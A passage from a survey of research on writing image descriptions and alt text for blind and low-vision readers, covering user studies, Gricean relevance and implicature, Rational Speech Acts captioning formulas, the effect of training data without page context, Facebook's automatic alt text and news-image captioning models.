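A high rating also doesn't prove that a description served the reader's purpose. None of these studies checked whether participants bought the right shirt or understood the article better. Participants could rate a description highly for its fluent, relevant-sounding detail even if it omitted the one fact they needed. However, agreement between the sighted participants and the blind and low-vision participants on overall quality and relevance hardly changed after the sighted group saw the photographs. Missing information is therefore less likely to have seriously distorted the ratings on average, though it could still have done so for particular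 images.

Wikipedia is also a narrow setting. Kreiss and colleagues chose articles that readers could easily understand without the image. They expect similar effects on social media but did not test this. Context could matter more, or in a different way, when an image carries information that the text lacks, as in a news report built around a photograph.

### Studies with newer models

Most recent preference studies test which of several machine-written descriptions people like, and few vary the page. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) asked eight blind and low-vision people to judge descriptions of indoor and outdoor scenes, each paired with a user's request. Five small open models wrote the descriptions, and GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, then revised them. Participants judged whether each description was frightening, sufficient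 and concise, and whether they could act on it. These criteria are sensible for someone about to cross a room, and they differ from those in the Wikipedia experiment because the purpose is different. Because the study concerns guidance through a scene, it does not test the finding that relevance to an article matters.

*CANVAS* (2026), a paper about describing art, cites An and colleagues as finding that automatic scores only weakly reflect which model-written descriptions blind and low-vision people prefer.

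Video provides a closer parallel to the Stangl studies. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), seven blind and low-vision people compared professional audio description, a spoken account of what happens on screen, with versions made using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons. Preferences varied considerably by person and by video genre. This fits the earlier pattern of differences by source and by person, although with seven people it is hard to separate the two effects.

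*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) comes closer to measuring success at a task. Evaluators checked whether a description answered a question that a blind or low-vision user had actually asked about the image. The model wrote the description without seeing the question. Because researchers made these judgments, the study tests whether the description contained the information but doesn't show whether users found it helpful.

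The older interviews are still relevant now that models are better, because they were about readers' needs, and a reader of the article on sculpture still needs to hear about the sculpture. Newer models could change the preference for length, since participants in the older studies often had little or no description to begin with. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, where blind and low-vision users compared context-aware and context-free descriptions of images on web pages.

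## What makes a detail relevant, and how a true description can mislead

Participants in the Wikipedia experiment had to decide for themselves what "relevant" meant. Philosophers and linguists who study conversation have tried to define the word, and their account applies fairly well to alt text. It also explains how a description can give a listener a false belief even though every sentence in it is true.

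### Grice's maxims

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and that each expects the other to say what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided this expectation into maxims. Under the maxims of Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. The only maxim of Relation is "Be relevant." The remaining maxims are to be truthful, have evidence for what one says, and be clear and brief.

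Listeners assume that speakers follow the maxims, so they can work out more than the words say. Grice called this extra meaning implicature. If a stranded driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is probably open, since otherwise the remark would be pointless. Listeners can also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writing a reference for a philosophy job says only that the candidate has excellent English and attends tutorials regularly. The teacher must know more than this and be aware that the employer wants more, so the employer concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

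Listeners can draw both kinds of inference from alt text. Someone who hears about a gazebo assumes it is relevant to the page. If the page is about sculpture and the description mentions none, they may assume the photograph shows none. They have little else to go on, because writers rarely state what is missing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, a study of the texts people write for images, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody would write "there are no parrots" for a picture of a dog and a cat without a special reason. Listeners therefore have to infer that something is absent when the description doesn't mention it, but the writer may have left it out because they thought it unimportant.

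Mentioning a detail gives it weight. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, a writer avoids "a cat left of a dog", though it is true, because the phrase makes one animal seem more important than the other for no reason. A writer who knew that the family had just adopted the cat would have a reason to focus on it.

Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much. Extra information might only waste the listener's time, and the maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But he also saw that it could mislead people who assume it has a point. In *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning*, Nie, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2020) give the example of a newspaper report on a match with a caption that mentions a player's ethnicity. Readers would infer that the newspaper thought the player's ethnicity mattered to the match. The same caption could be appropriate in an article about diversity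 in athletics.

Alt text can't convey everything a sighted reader sees in a photograph of a person without adding emphasis, because the writer has to choose to mention each detail. This may be partly why participants in the 2020 interviews by Stangl and colleagues disagreed about whether descriptions should mention race.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neo-Gricean theories modify Grice's principles, while relevance theories replace them with a principle of communicative efficiency. The examples above don't depend on which theory is right.

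### False beliefs from true sentences

A speaker can imply something false by saying something true. The lecture slides *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2* give an example in which B has pocketed A's wallet. A asks whether B knows where it is, and B replies, "I saw it on the kitchen table earlier." This may be true, but A assumes that B would have mentioned anything more useful, and goes to look in the kitchen.

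Alt text can mislead by omission without any dishonesty, depending on what the reader is trying to learn. Suppose a photograph of a living room shows a damp patch on the ceiling, and the alt text is "A bright living room with large windows and an oak floor". On a property website, a buyer might reasonably expect the description to mention damage and conclude that there is none. In an article about oak floors, the same omission would do no harm, because nobody reads that article to find out about the ceiling.

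A description that leaves out information is merely unhelpful if the listener knows the information is missing. A buyer who hears only "a room in a house" learns nothing about the ceiling, but would probably realize this and ask the agent. A buyer who has heard about the bright room and the oak floor has less reason to ask, so a misleading description is worse than an unhelpful one, even when it contains more information.

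In the article on sculpture, the gazebo description is unhelpful to a listener who suspects a mix-up and misleading to one who concludes that the photograph contains no sculpture. Grice expected that listeners may be unsure which explanation a speaker is implying when several would make the remark cooperative.

By his definition, though, the gazebo description may have no implicature. He required speakers to expect that their listeners could work out the implied meaning, and the person who described the gazebo had a different article in mind. If a media library then copies the text to the article on sculpture, nobody means anything by leaving the sculpture out. The listener still draws the inference, because the alt text doesn't show whether its writer had seen the page.

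Grice noted that speakers can cancel an implicature by making clear that they are not following the maxims. A label such as "Automatic description, made without the article" might do this for alt text. It would warn listeners not to infer much from an omission, but it would also make every description longer, and listeners still wouldn't learn about the sculpture.

### The question behind the page

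Grice admitted that "Be relevant" hid problems he found very hard, including what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. A common answer in linguistics is that a remark is relevant if it helps to answer a question. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts 2012, first circulated in 1996) treats conversation as a joint inquiry organized around questions, many of them unspoken. Large questions break down into smaller ones. For example, an encyclopedia article on sculpture might raise the question of what the sculpture in its photograph is like, which breaks down into questions about its material, pose and size.

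In this theory, a question divides the possible states of the world into groups, one for each complete answer. It can divide images in the same way. A question about the sculpture's material puts every picture of a bronze sculpture in one group and every picture of a marble one in another, regardless of any gazebo in the picture.

*Notions of at issueness* gives a definition of relevance in terms of probability. A statement p is relevant to a question if, for at least one answer q,

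Pr(q) ≠ Pr(q | p)

Here Pr(q) is the probability of the answer before the listener learns p, and Pr(q | p) is the probability after. The test is very sensitive. If parks with hexagonal gazebos had bronze sculptures slightly more often than other parks, the gazebo's shape would count as relevant to the sculpture's material. The test can exclude details, but it doesn't rank the ones that pass, and a writer with room for twenty words needs a ranking.

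The details that best identify a picture may not be the ones the reader needs. *When More Words Say Less* measures how well a description distinguishes one image from thousands of others, and explains that this measure ignores relevance. A red-roofed house in the background may identify a photograph better than the person in a hat at the front, even if the reader only wants to know about the person.

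### A formula for choosing what to say

Nie and colleagues turned the idea of an implicit question into a method for writing captions, in the loose machine-learning sense. To an ordinary captioning program that sees only the image, they added a simulated listener, which guesses which image a caption describes, and a simulated speaker, which favors captions that help the listener guess correctly. The method applies the Rational Speech Acts model, a mathematical version of Grice's ideas. Their innovation was to have the listener identify only the right group of images, not the exact image.

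The listener's beliefs come from Bayes' rule:

L(i | w) = S₀(w | i) P(i) / Σ S₀(w | i′) P(i′), summed over all images i′

The score of a caption is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the right group:

U(i, w, C) = log Σ L(i′ | w), summed over the images i′ in the same group as i

The speaker then chooses captions with probability

S(w | i, C) ∝ exp(α U(i, w, C) − cost(w))

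The symbols have these meanings:

- *i* is the image to describe, *i′* stands for any image in the set, and *w* is a caption.
- *C* is the question, in the form of a division of the images into groups.
- *P(i)* is the probability of an image before the listener hears anything. Nie and colleagues make all images equally likely.
- *S₀(w | i)* is the probability that the ordinary captioning program gives caption w for image i.
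- *L(i | w)* is the probability that the listener gives to image i after hearing w.
- *U* is the caption's score. Its maximum is 0, when the listener is certain of the right group.
- *α* is the speaker's rationality, meaning how strongly the score affects the choice. At 0, the score has no effect.
- *cost(w)* is a penalty for captions that the ordinary program finds unlikely, equal to −log S₀(w | i).
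- *∝* means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the total for all captions turns the results into probabilities.

If p is the probability that the listener assigns to the right group, the speaker's formula simplifies to S₀(w | i) × p^α. Here S₀(w | i) is the ordinary program's preference for a caption, and p measures how well the caption answers the question.

### Four parks

Suppose a photograph could show any of four equally likely park scenes, in which the gazebo is either hexagonal or round and the sculpture is either bronze or marble. The actual photograph shows a hexagonal gazebo and a bronze sculpture. The speaker can say "a bronze sculpture" or "a hexagonal gazebo", and the ordinary program is equally likely to produce each.

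After "a bronze sculpture", the listener is left with two scenes, one with each shape of gazebo. If the question is about the sculpture's material, both scenes are in the right group, so p is 1. After "a hexagonal gazebo", the two remaining scenes have different sculptures, and only one is in the right group, so p is 1/2.

| Phrase | p if the question is the sculpture's material | p if the question is the gazebo's shape |
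|---|---|---|
| "a bronze sculpture" | 1 | 1/2 |
| "a hexagonal gazebo" | 1/2 | 1 |

For the question about the sculpture, the speaker mentions the sculpture with probability

1^α / (1^α + (1/2)^α)

This probability is 2/3 when α is 1 and 16/17, or about 0.94, when α is 4. If the question is about the gazebo's shape, the columns swap and the speaker mentions the gazebo with those same probabilities, even though the photograph, the two phrases and the ordinary program have not changed. If the listener had to identify the exact scene, each phrase would give a probability of 1/2, and the speaker would have no reason to prefer either.

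The formula has a weakness. "A bronze sculpture and a hexagonal gazebo" also gives a probability of 1 for the question about the sculpture, so it scores as well as "a bronze sculpture" despite the unnecessary detail. Nie and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which replaces U with

(1 − β) U + β H

H is the entropy of the listener's beliefs within the right group. It is high when the listener considers many of the images there equally likely, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight H gets. The short phrase leaves two scenes equally likely, while the long one leaves only one. With the paper's settings (α = 10 and β = 0.4), the speaker would be 16 times as likely to choose the short phrase as the long one if the ordinary program assigned them equal probability.

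### Questions about birds

Nie and colleagues tested the method on 11,788 photographs of North American birds, labeled for features such as wing color and bill shape, and used the labels to create 17 questions. The captioning program needed no further training because the speaker and listener only influenced its choice of words as it wrote.

In the main test, 105 people on Mechanical Turk tried to answer questions about photographs using only the captions. They found an answer in 21% of the ordinary program's captions, 42% to 44% of those from the two question-sensitive versions, and 33% of captions written by people with no question in mind. Adding the question to the program's input thus roughly doubled its success rate, and a fairly weak program did better than human writers who didn't have the question.

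The captions still contained a lot that nobody had asked about. In an automatic test, the second version raised the share of captions that addressed the right question from 21% to 47%. But its precision, which falls when a caption also addresses other questions, was only 17%, compared with 11% for the ordinary program and 19% for the first version. By this measure, the entropy term did not discourage superfluous details as intended.

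The test with people also didn't check whether the answers were true, and a question can direct a program to a detail without making it describe that detail correctly. One photograph shows an all-black crow, which the ordinary program correctly described as completely black. Given a question about the color of the belly, the second version described it as white. That caption answers the question, so it would have counted as a success.

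For everyday scenes, Nie and colleagues took questions from an existing dataset and grouped the images by the answers to those questions. They showed only selected examples, including a caption that mentioned a bathtub when the question was about a toilet.

### Exam images described with and without the question

Newer models can take a question as text, so they don't need groups of images to represent it. *QG-CoC* (2025), a method for answering questions about several images, includes prompts for a caption with only the key information related to the question.

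*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) compares image descriptions written with and without the exam question. Its 1,422 multiple-choice questions come from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities, and 610 of them include images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, described each image twice in Portuguese, once from the image alone and once with the question and answer options. Eighteen language models then answered the questions using these descriptions in place of the images.

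The descriptions GPT-4o wrote when given the question were about half as long on average, yet accuracy was nearly the same. On the questions with images, DeepSeek-V3 got 73.9% right with the short descriptions and 74.1% with the long ones, and GPT-4o got 71.8% and 72.9%. The largest difference for any model was three percentage points, in favor of the short descriptions. Most of what GPT-4o left out was evidently not needed to answer the questions. A person using a screen reader would hear the shorter descriptions in about half the time.

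These results need some caution because the models could often answer without any description. GPT-4o got 68.3% right without one, so the descriptions affected relatively few questions. GPT-4o also saw the answer options while describing the images, so it could have hinted at the right answer, although the short descriptions should then have produced clearly higher scores. An exam also prints its question next to the image, whereas someone writing alt text usually has to guess what a reader wants to know.

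### Several questions at once

Readers of a real page rarely have just one question about an image. *CaptionQA* (2025), a test of whether captions can replace images, has about 50 questions per image. In the park example, mentioning both objects answers both questions, but no alt text of reasonable length could answer 50.

A writer could instead give more weight to the questions that more readers are likely to have. Suppose four in five readers of a page want to know about the sculpture and the fifth wants to know about the gazebo. Averaging the scores for the two questions with these weights lowers the probability that the speaker mentions the sculpture from 0.94 to 0.84 when α is 4. Someone has to supply the weights, because the formula doesn't determine them.

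The type of website gives only a rough idea of what a reader wants to know. For *Context VQA*, 55 online participants imagined an image on a particular kind of site and wrote questions that someone with only a description of it might ask. Images on travel sites drew twice as many "where" questions as average, and those on social media drew 2.8 times as many "who" questions. But across all the sites, the most common questions began with "what" or asked for a yes or no. The differences between sites were larger when participants couldn't see the image and had to rely on a description, which is closer to a blind reader's situation.

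Readers also want more than the details relevant to the page. For example, they want to be able to imagine the image, which mattered about as much as relevance in the Wikipedia experiment. "A bronze sculpture" may give the detail relevant to the article, but it doesn't let readers picture the park or decide whether to visit it.

Grice noted that people often give information, like money, without knowing how the recipient will use it. He suggested that speakers include a detail if it would help listeners answer many different further questions for themselves. This supports including who, where and what is happening, the core of the minimum description that Stangl and colleagues found, because these details help with many other questions. It doesn't support adding everything else that is visible. In Kreiss and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings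 of descriptions had a correlation of 0.33 with their ratings of how free the descriptions were from irrelevant information.

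## Why descriptions made from the image alone stress the wrong details

A model that receives only a photograph still has to mention some details first and leave others out. It learns these priorities largely from the descriptions in its training data. Many of those descriptions are not paired with a page, either because their writers never saw one or because the people who assembled the data discarded it.

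### Training data without pages

Mechanical Turk workers wrote over a million captions for Flickr photographs for the dataset described in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015). They saw each photograph without a surrounding page. The instructions told them to describe "all the important parts of the scene" and no unimportant details, to write at least eight words, and not to give people proper names, but didn't specify what the parts should be important for. *Concadia*, by Kreiss and colleagues, points out that writers in this position can only fall back on "cognitive priors and heuristics", roughly their general sense of what matters in a picture.

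People share some of that general sense. Chen and colleagues checked how often different writers used the same word for the same image. Writers were likely to mention an elephant if the photograph contained one, but they used "bright" inconsistently. A simple model fitted these results fairly well by giving each word a single probability that a writer will use it when the thing it names is present, whatever else is in the image. The captions therefore reflect something close to a fixed ranking of what is worth mentioning, with elephants near the top.

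Conceptual Captions, another widely used dataset, consists of images and alt text collected from the web. The people who wrote that alt text usually knew the page, but the dataset doesn't include it. If someone described a church's roof for an article about roofs, a model trained on this data can't learn why the description focused on the roof. The dataset's creators also simplified the alt text. *Alt-Text with Context* (Srivatsan, Florez and colleagues, 2023) reports an average length of 10 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves room for little besides the main subject. The alt text in the paper's own dataset, collected from Twitter together with the tweets, averages 40.

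A description written without the page can also be less accurate. In one of Srivatsan and colleagues' examples, a model could easily mistake a photographed stack of election flyers for books or magazines, but the accompanying tweet identifies them.

### Averaging over pages

Suppose a model learns to imitate its training descriptions as closely as possible but never sees the pages they came from. The best it can do is to learn

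p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | x, c), summed over all contexts c

Here x is the image, y is a description and c is a type of page. The term p(c | x) is the probability that an image like this one comes from a page of type c, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that a writer would write y for the image on such a page. The model learns an average of what writers would say on different types of page, with more weight on the types where images like this one are more common.

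An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a photograph shows a sofa in a living room, and every description focuses on either the room or the sofa. Of the training pages with pictures like this, 80% are general pages, such as blogs and news sites, and 20% are shops. Writers focus on the room 90% of the time on general pages and 10% of the time in shops. The probability that the model focuses on the room is then

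0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

When the photograph is on a shop page, 90% of writers would describe the sofa, but the model still does so only 26% of the time. If its developers have set it to always choose the most likely description, it never describes the sofa. Yet it has made no error about the photograph and has learned its training data perfectly.

More training data with the same mix of pages wouldn't help, because the model would only estimate the 0.74 figure more precisely. Better object recognition would help only if it let the model infer the type of page from the picture. Studio lighting and carefully arranged cushions, for example, suggest a shop. If 90% of such pictures came from shops, the probability of focusing on the room would drop to 0.18. An image-only model should therefore do fairly well with pictures typical of one kind of page and worse with pictures that suit several,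 such as the park photograph with the gazebo and the sculpture.

The formula is only approximate for current chat models, because their developers further train them with instructions and human ratings. But raters who judge descriptions without seeing a page also have to guess what a reader might want, so their ratings are likely to favor an all-purpose description too.

### Facebook's automatic alt text

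In 2016, Facebook became the first large service to describe images from the image alone, when it began generating alt text for photographs on its iPhone app with software that recognized about 100 concepts. A typical result was "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." The descriptions always listed people first, then objects, then the setting. The order of the objects depended on the software's confidence score for each one, so an easily recognized tree could come before the object that the post was about.

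*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook chose the concepts for its automatic alt text. Thirty people tagged three to ten prominent things in each of 200,000 randomly selected public photographs. Facebook took the 200 most frequent tags and removed 103 that were sensitive, vague or hard to recognize. It applied the remaining 97 to every photograph on the service, whatever the post was about.

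Hanley and colleagues object that a concept can be common in photographs in general without being important to a particular one. They cite an exhibit by the artist Lior Zalmanson, who ran famous photographs through the system. For a picture of President Kennedy riding through Dallas moments before his assassination, it produced "Ten people, car". They also discuss whether such a system should mention a wheelchair. Software can recognize one reliably, but greater accuracy would not settle whether to mention it, because a wheelchair is essential to the meaning of some posts, while in others mentioning it draws needless attention to someone's disability.

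Each detail matters even more in a very short description. If alt text contains only "person" and "red nail polish", a listener may take the nail polish as a clue to the person's gender.

Facebook's engineers recognized part of this difficulty from the start, writing in 2016 that identifying the salient things in an image is very different from identifying the most interesting ones, and that the background is sometimes what makes a photograph significant. People who tried the system in Facebook's lab reacted positively, according to *Automatic Alt-text* (2017). Opinion outside the lab was more mixed. Hanley and colleagues quote the accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet, who called the feature "famously useless in the blind community".

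Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) announced photo-description software that recognized over 1,200 concepts and judged their prominence by size and position. If a mountain took up much more of the picture than the house at its foot, the software labeled it the primary object. That is a reasonable guess for a holiday photograph but a poor one if the person posting it has just bought the house. Screen reader users had told Facebook that they wanted more detail about photographs from friends and family, so the company offered a short description by default and a longer one on request. In November 2021, it stopped including people's names because it was cutting back its use of facial recognition.

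### When a description doesn't fit the post

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2016), six blind Twitter users went through 14 tweets whose images had been described by Microsoft's software. Four of the descriptions were completely wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people may say "our best days are behind us", and the photograph showed her walking onto a stage. The software described this as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant said the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder were an older man. The researchers had warned participants that descriptions could be wrong, but participants tended to invent a connection between the tweet and the description instead of suspecting a mistake.

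MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. On a three-point scale, average trust was slightly higher for descriptions that fitted the tweet (2.0) than for those that didn't (1.9). Wording that stressed the chance of error ("There's a 90% chance I'm wrong") reduced trust in the ill-fitting descriptions slightly, to 1.8, compared with 2.0 for wording that stressed confidence.

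The ill-fitting descriptions in this experiment were also false, so the results apply only indirectly to true descriptions with the wrong emphasis. Still, readers who find a reason for a nonexistent skateboarder to be in an image could probably also find a reason for a description to mention a real gazebo. A sighted friend asked to check the gazebo description may even confirm that it is correct.

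### What current models mention

Models have improved a lot since then, and false descriptions like the skateboarder are much less common, but their descriptions still emphasize different details than people's do. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 307 photographs of complex scenes. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object at a time, producing 1,306 altered pictures. The models and 227 people then wrote one-sentence descriptions of the originals and the altered versions.

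An object's importance was one minus the average similarity in meaning between descriptions of the scene with the object and descriptions of the scene with it removed. If removing a fishing rod changes the description more than removing anything else, the rod is the key object. Two groups of people agreed on the key object in 73% of scenes, while the models matched people's choice in only 57% to 65%. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to objects that were large, central or high in contrast, and their descriptions changed less when a person was removed from the scene. Models that relied more on size tended to agree less with people.

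In one scene, people treated a fishing rod as the key object, but all 19 models missed it, and a white bird that took up more of the picture had more effect on their descriptions. Part of this gap may come from the method, which scores how much a description depends on an object rather than whether it mentions the object. When the rod was removed from the picture, some people thought the remaining equipment was trash. Models often inferred that somebody had been fishing, or described the rod as if it were still there, so their descriptions changed little, even if the originals had mentioned the rod.

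The people in this study also saw the images without a page, so the 73% measures agreement among viewers who were guessing what mattered. A model that matched them perfectly would have better defaults, but it would still have no information about whether the photograph was for an article about fishing or one about birds.

*Focus Where It Counts* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the order in which a model mentions objects. For an image of a street crossing, a human annotator ranked the crosswalk first, then the traffic light, people and a bicycle. LLaVA, an open model, began with the people. Liang and colleagues trained a version to mention objects in order of importance, and here it began with the crosswalk and the light. That order suits someone about to cross the road, but it is still a default, and it would be wrong for a news story about the people crossing.

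*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles, 2025) checked image descriptions against real questions from blind users. Given only the photograph and an instruction to prioritize what the user most likely needed, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the user's question, which it had not seen, in 63.0% of 92 cases. The figure rose to 76.1% when the model also received four questions that other blind people had asked about similar photographs, which gave it some evidence of the photographer's likely purpose. Some of the remaining failures were reading errors unrelated to priorities. For example, the model read a temperature setting of 75 degrees as 73 without the past questions and 77 with them.

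### Longer descriptions

A model that tries to describe everything, instead of choosing which details to include, can still leave some out. *CaptionQA* tests descriptions by having a second model answer questions about an image from its description alone. Increasing the average length from 21 to 317 words improved the results by about 34 percentage points, but going from 317 to 471 words added only 0.35 points. GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly when it could see the images, but accuracy was about nine points lower when the answers had to come from its descriptions.

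Longer descriptions therefore recover many of the details that short ones leave out. But a person listening at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute needs about two minutes to hear the 317 words that the second model can search almost instantly. Experienced screen reader users listen faster, but they still can't easily skip to the sentence about the sculpture when they don't know where it is or whether it exists.

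Blind users in recent studies complain about descriptions that include details they don't need. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) were frustrated by what the paper calls "Whole Scene Bias". One participant, who wanted to know about a specific item, objected, "I don't need to know there's a table there." In *Say It My Way* (2026), participants wanted short answers when trying to identify something, such as whether a bag contained broccoli or a park bench was empty. They found it too much when the system read out a package's whole ingredient list. Almost all preferred to ask their question before or while taking the picture.

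Some purposes call for longer descriptions, so the same street can need descriptions of different lengths. In *SceneScout* (2025), blind participants who used descriptions of street-level photographs preferred short and medium ones for previewing a route, and medium and long ones for exploring a place.

Many participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* preferred a short description with follow-up questions. This format avoids a long wait and works well when people know what they are looking for, but a reader who has heard only about a gazebo might never think to ask about a sculpture.

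### The case for context-free descriptions

One advantage of a description made without the page is that people can reuse it. Kreiss and colleagues mention that Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia's images, has context-independent descriptions that serve image search. Someone searching for gazebos should be able to find the park photograph even if the only article that uses it is about sculpture. Many other images have no page to draw on, such as a photograph a blind person takes of a can in their kitchen.

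A description made from the image alone can also help readers catch errors on the page. If an article about one bird mistakenly shows another, a description based on the article may repeat the wrong name, while one made without it could give the reader a chance to notice the mistake. The interviews by MacLeod and colleagues suggest that many readers would explain the mismatch away, but one participant said he was less inclined to trust a description when he couldn't see how it related to the tweet.

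Context-free descriptions may also include things that the page's author overlooked or preferred not to mention. Hanley and colleagues quote guidelines from Cooper Hewitt, a New York design museum, under which blind visitors should generally hear about anything sighted visitors can see. The museum provides a short description by default and a longer one for those who want it. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, evaluators preferred the description guided by past questions in 54.3% of cases, the context-free one in 20.7%, and neither in the rest. When they preferred the context-free description, it was often because it covered more, including problems with the photograph.

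A property listing is unlikely to mention a damp patch on the ceiling. A thorough description made from the photograph alone might mention it, because that description isn't meant to sell the property. But the patch is small, faint and near the edge of the picture, and Wen and colleagues found that models give such details less weight than people do.

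## Training models on the image and its surrounding text

A model that receives only a photograph learns p(y | x), the probability that a writer would produce description y for image x, averaged over the pages the image might come from. To teach a model to write for a particular page, researchers add the text that accompanies the image, t, to its input. The model then learns

p(y | x, t)

Each training example consists of an image, its text and a description that someone wrote for the image on that page. The model predicts the description one token at a time, and training adjusts it to reduce

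−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, t), summed over the n tokens of the description

This quantity is small when the model gives a high probability to the words the person actually chose.

In the invented example of the sofa, 90% of writers on shop pages focused on the sofa, but the image-only model did so 26% of the time. If the surrounding text contains a price and a delivery date, a model can recognize the page as a shop and learn that 90% of writers on such pages focus on the sofa. It still has to infer the reader's purpose, which the text rarely states.

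The surrounding text can indicate which visible details matter, as an article about sculpture does for the park photograph. It can also supply facts that the picture doesn't show, such as a person's name. Either can raise automatic scores, so a higher score doesn't show that a model has become better at choosing details.

### Names from news articles

News photographs were an early test of this approach because newspapers publish them with both an article and a caption. For *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* (2019), Biten, Gomez and colleagues collected 466,000 images from New York Times articles published between 2010 and 2018. Names, dates and similar items make up about 20% of the words in the captions of this dataset, called GoodNews. At least one such item appears in 95% of its captions, but none appear in the COCO captions.

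A captioning model of that period chose each word from a fixed vocabulary. The one in this study knew about 35,000 words, so it could not write the name of someone who had only just appeared in the news. Biten and colleagues therefore split the task into two stages, which they called template generation and named entity insertion:

1. Software replaces the names in the training captions with their types. "Albert Einstein taught in Princeton University in 1921" becomes "PERSON_ taught in ORGANIZATION_ in DATE_". The model learns to write templates like this from the image and the article.
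2. As the model writes each word, it gives a weight to every sentence in the article. When it writes a placeholder, the system fills it with a name of the right type from the sentence with the highest weight.

For a photograph of an orchestra, an older image-only system generated the caption "A group of people standing around a table," while the new system generated "JoAnn Falletta performing at the Buffalo Philharmonic Orchestra."

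The main score in this research is CIDEr, which measures how many words and phrases a generated text shares with one written by a person. Rare words, which include most names, count for more, and researchers usually multiply the score by 100. An image-only model that wrote no names scored 1.67 on GoodNews. When Biten and colleagues had an image-only model write templates and filled them with random names of the right type from the article, the score rose to 10.03. Choosing names from the sentences most similar to the template raised it to 12.15. When the model also used the article to write the template, the best score was 12.79. Most of the gain came from inserting names from the article, even randomly chosen ones, and very little came from the article's influence on the rest of the sentence.

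Most of the names the system inserted did not match a name in the journalist's caption. About 9% matched exactly, or 21% counting partial matches such as a surname. Twenty people compared the system's captions with captions built from image-only templates, which were also filled with names from the article. They chose the system's caption as closer to the journalist's in 53% of cases. Two people who captioned 20 of the images had an average CIDEr score of 39.58, so even human writers were far from reproducing the journalists' wording.

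Even output with a perfect score would not be suitable as alt text, because the model is trained to reproduce captions that journalists write for people looking at the photograph. Adjectives make up 5% of the words in GoodNews captions, compared with 27% in COCO. Someone who hears that Falletta is performing doesn't learn that she is conducting, or what the orchestra and the hall look like. The names are still useful, because participants in Stangl and colleagues' scenario study wanted to know who was in a picture wherever they found it.

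### Later news captioning systems

A year later, *Transform and Tell* (Tran, Mathews and Xie, 2020) replaced the two stages with a single model that builds words from smaller parts, so it can spell a name it has never seen. The model also links the words of the caption to faces and objects in the image. The best CIDEr score on GoodNews rose from 13 to 54. The paper's own dataset, NYTimes800k, records where in the article each image appears, which helps identify the relevant passage. *Visual News* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of more than one million news images with their articles and captions.

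General vision-language models can process a whole article, but early ones made little use of the names in it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EAMA*, found that LLaVA-1.5, an open model, put an average of 1.22 names in each GoodNews caption, compared with 3.43 in the journalists' captions. They trained another open model, InstructBLIP, on two extra tasks. One was to identify whether a sentence from the article mentioned any visible person or thing named in the caption. The other was to pick out the names used in the caption from all those in the article. The researchers then added the sentences and names that the model selected to its input before it wrote the caption. This gave better automatic scores than all previous methods on GoodNews and NYTimes800k. Supplying more of the article was not enough, because the model also needed a concise input.

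Without any text, a model has to recognize people and places or guess. *Beyond Generation* (2025) reports that about 69% of the names in captions from a small open model, Qwen2-VL-2B, were wrong or invented. To correct this, it checks the names against a database of facts. In *Beyond Vision*, Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2025) instead retrieve outside text about the event and give it to the model with the image. This could help with an archive photograph that has been separated from its article, although the retrieved text describes the event and doesn't explain why a particular page uses the picture.

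In *MUNIChus*, Chen, Plum and colleagues (2026) tested models on BBC news images in nine languages. An image-only captioning model, with its output translated from English, had an average CIDEr score of 4.03. GPT-4o scored 26.25 when given the article and an instruction to name people, places and organizations, and 36.17 when also given three randomly chosen examples. Aya Vision, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had the best overall score, 56.34, after training on the BBC captions, but it scored only 10.19 in Sinhala. CIDEr scores depend on the dataset, so these can't be compared with scores on GoodNews. The tests didn't include the leading models of late 2026.

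Some of the benefit of training probably came from learning how BBC journalists write. For one photograph, GPT-4o wrote "Residents at Oak Court enjoy a flower-arranging class in Blaby." The journalist's caption named one of the residents, Patricia Tomlinson, and said she was with friends. Both captions are reasonable, but GPT-4o's gets a lower CIDEr score because its wording differs from the journalist's.

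Chen and colleagues also tried giving models examples whose images looked like the test image, but these did not clearly work better than random examples. One test photograph, of a train, had a caption about new journey options on London's Elizabeth line. The most similar training images had captions about housing near stations, a suspended strike and the seating on new trains. The pictures looked alike, but the articles used them to make different points.

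### Wikipedia images with their paragraphs

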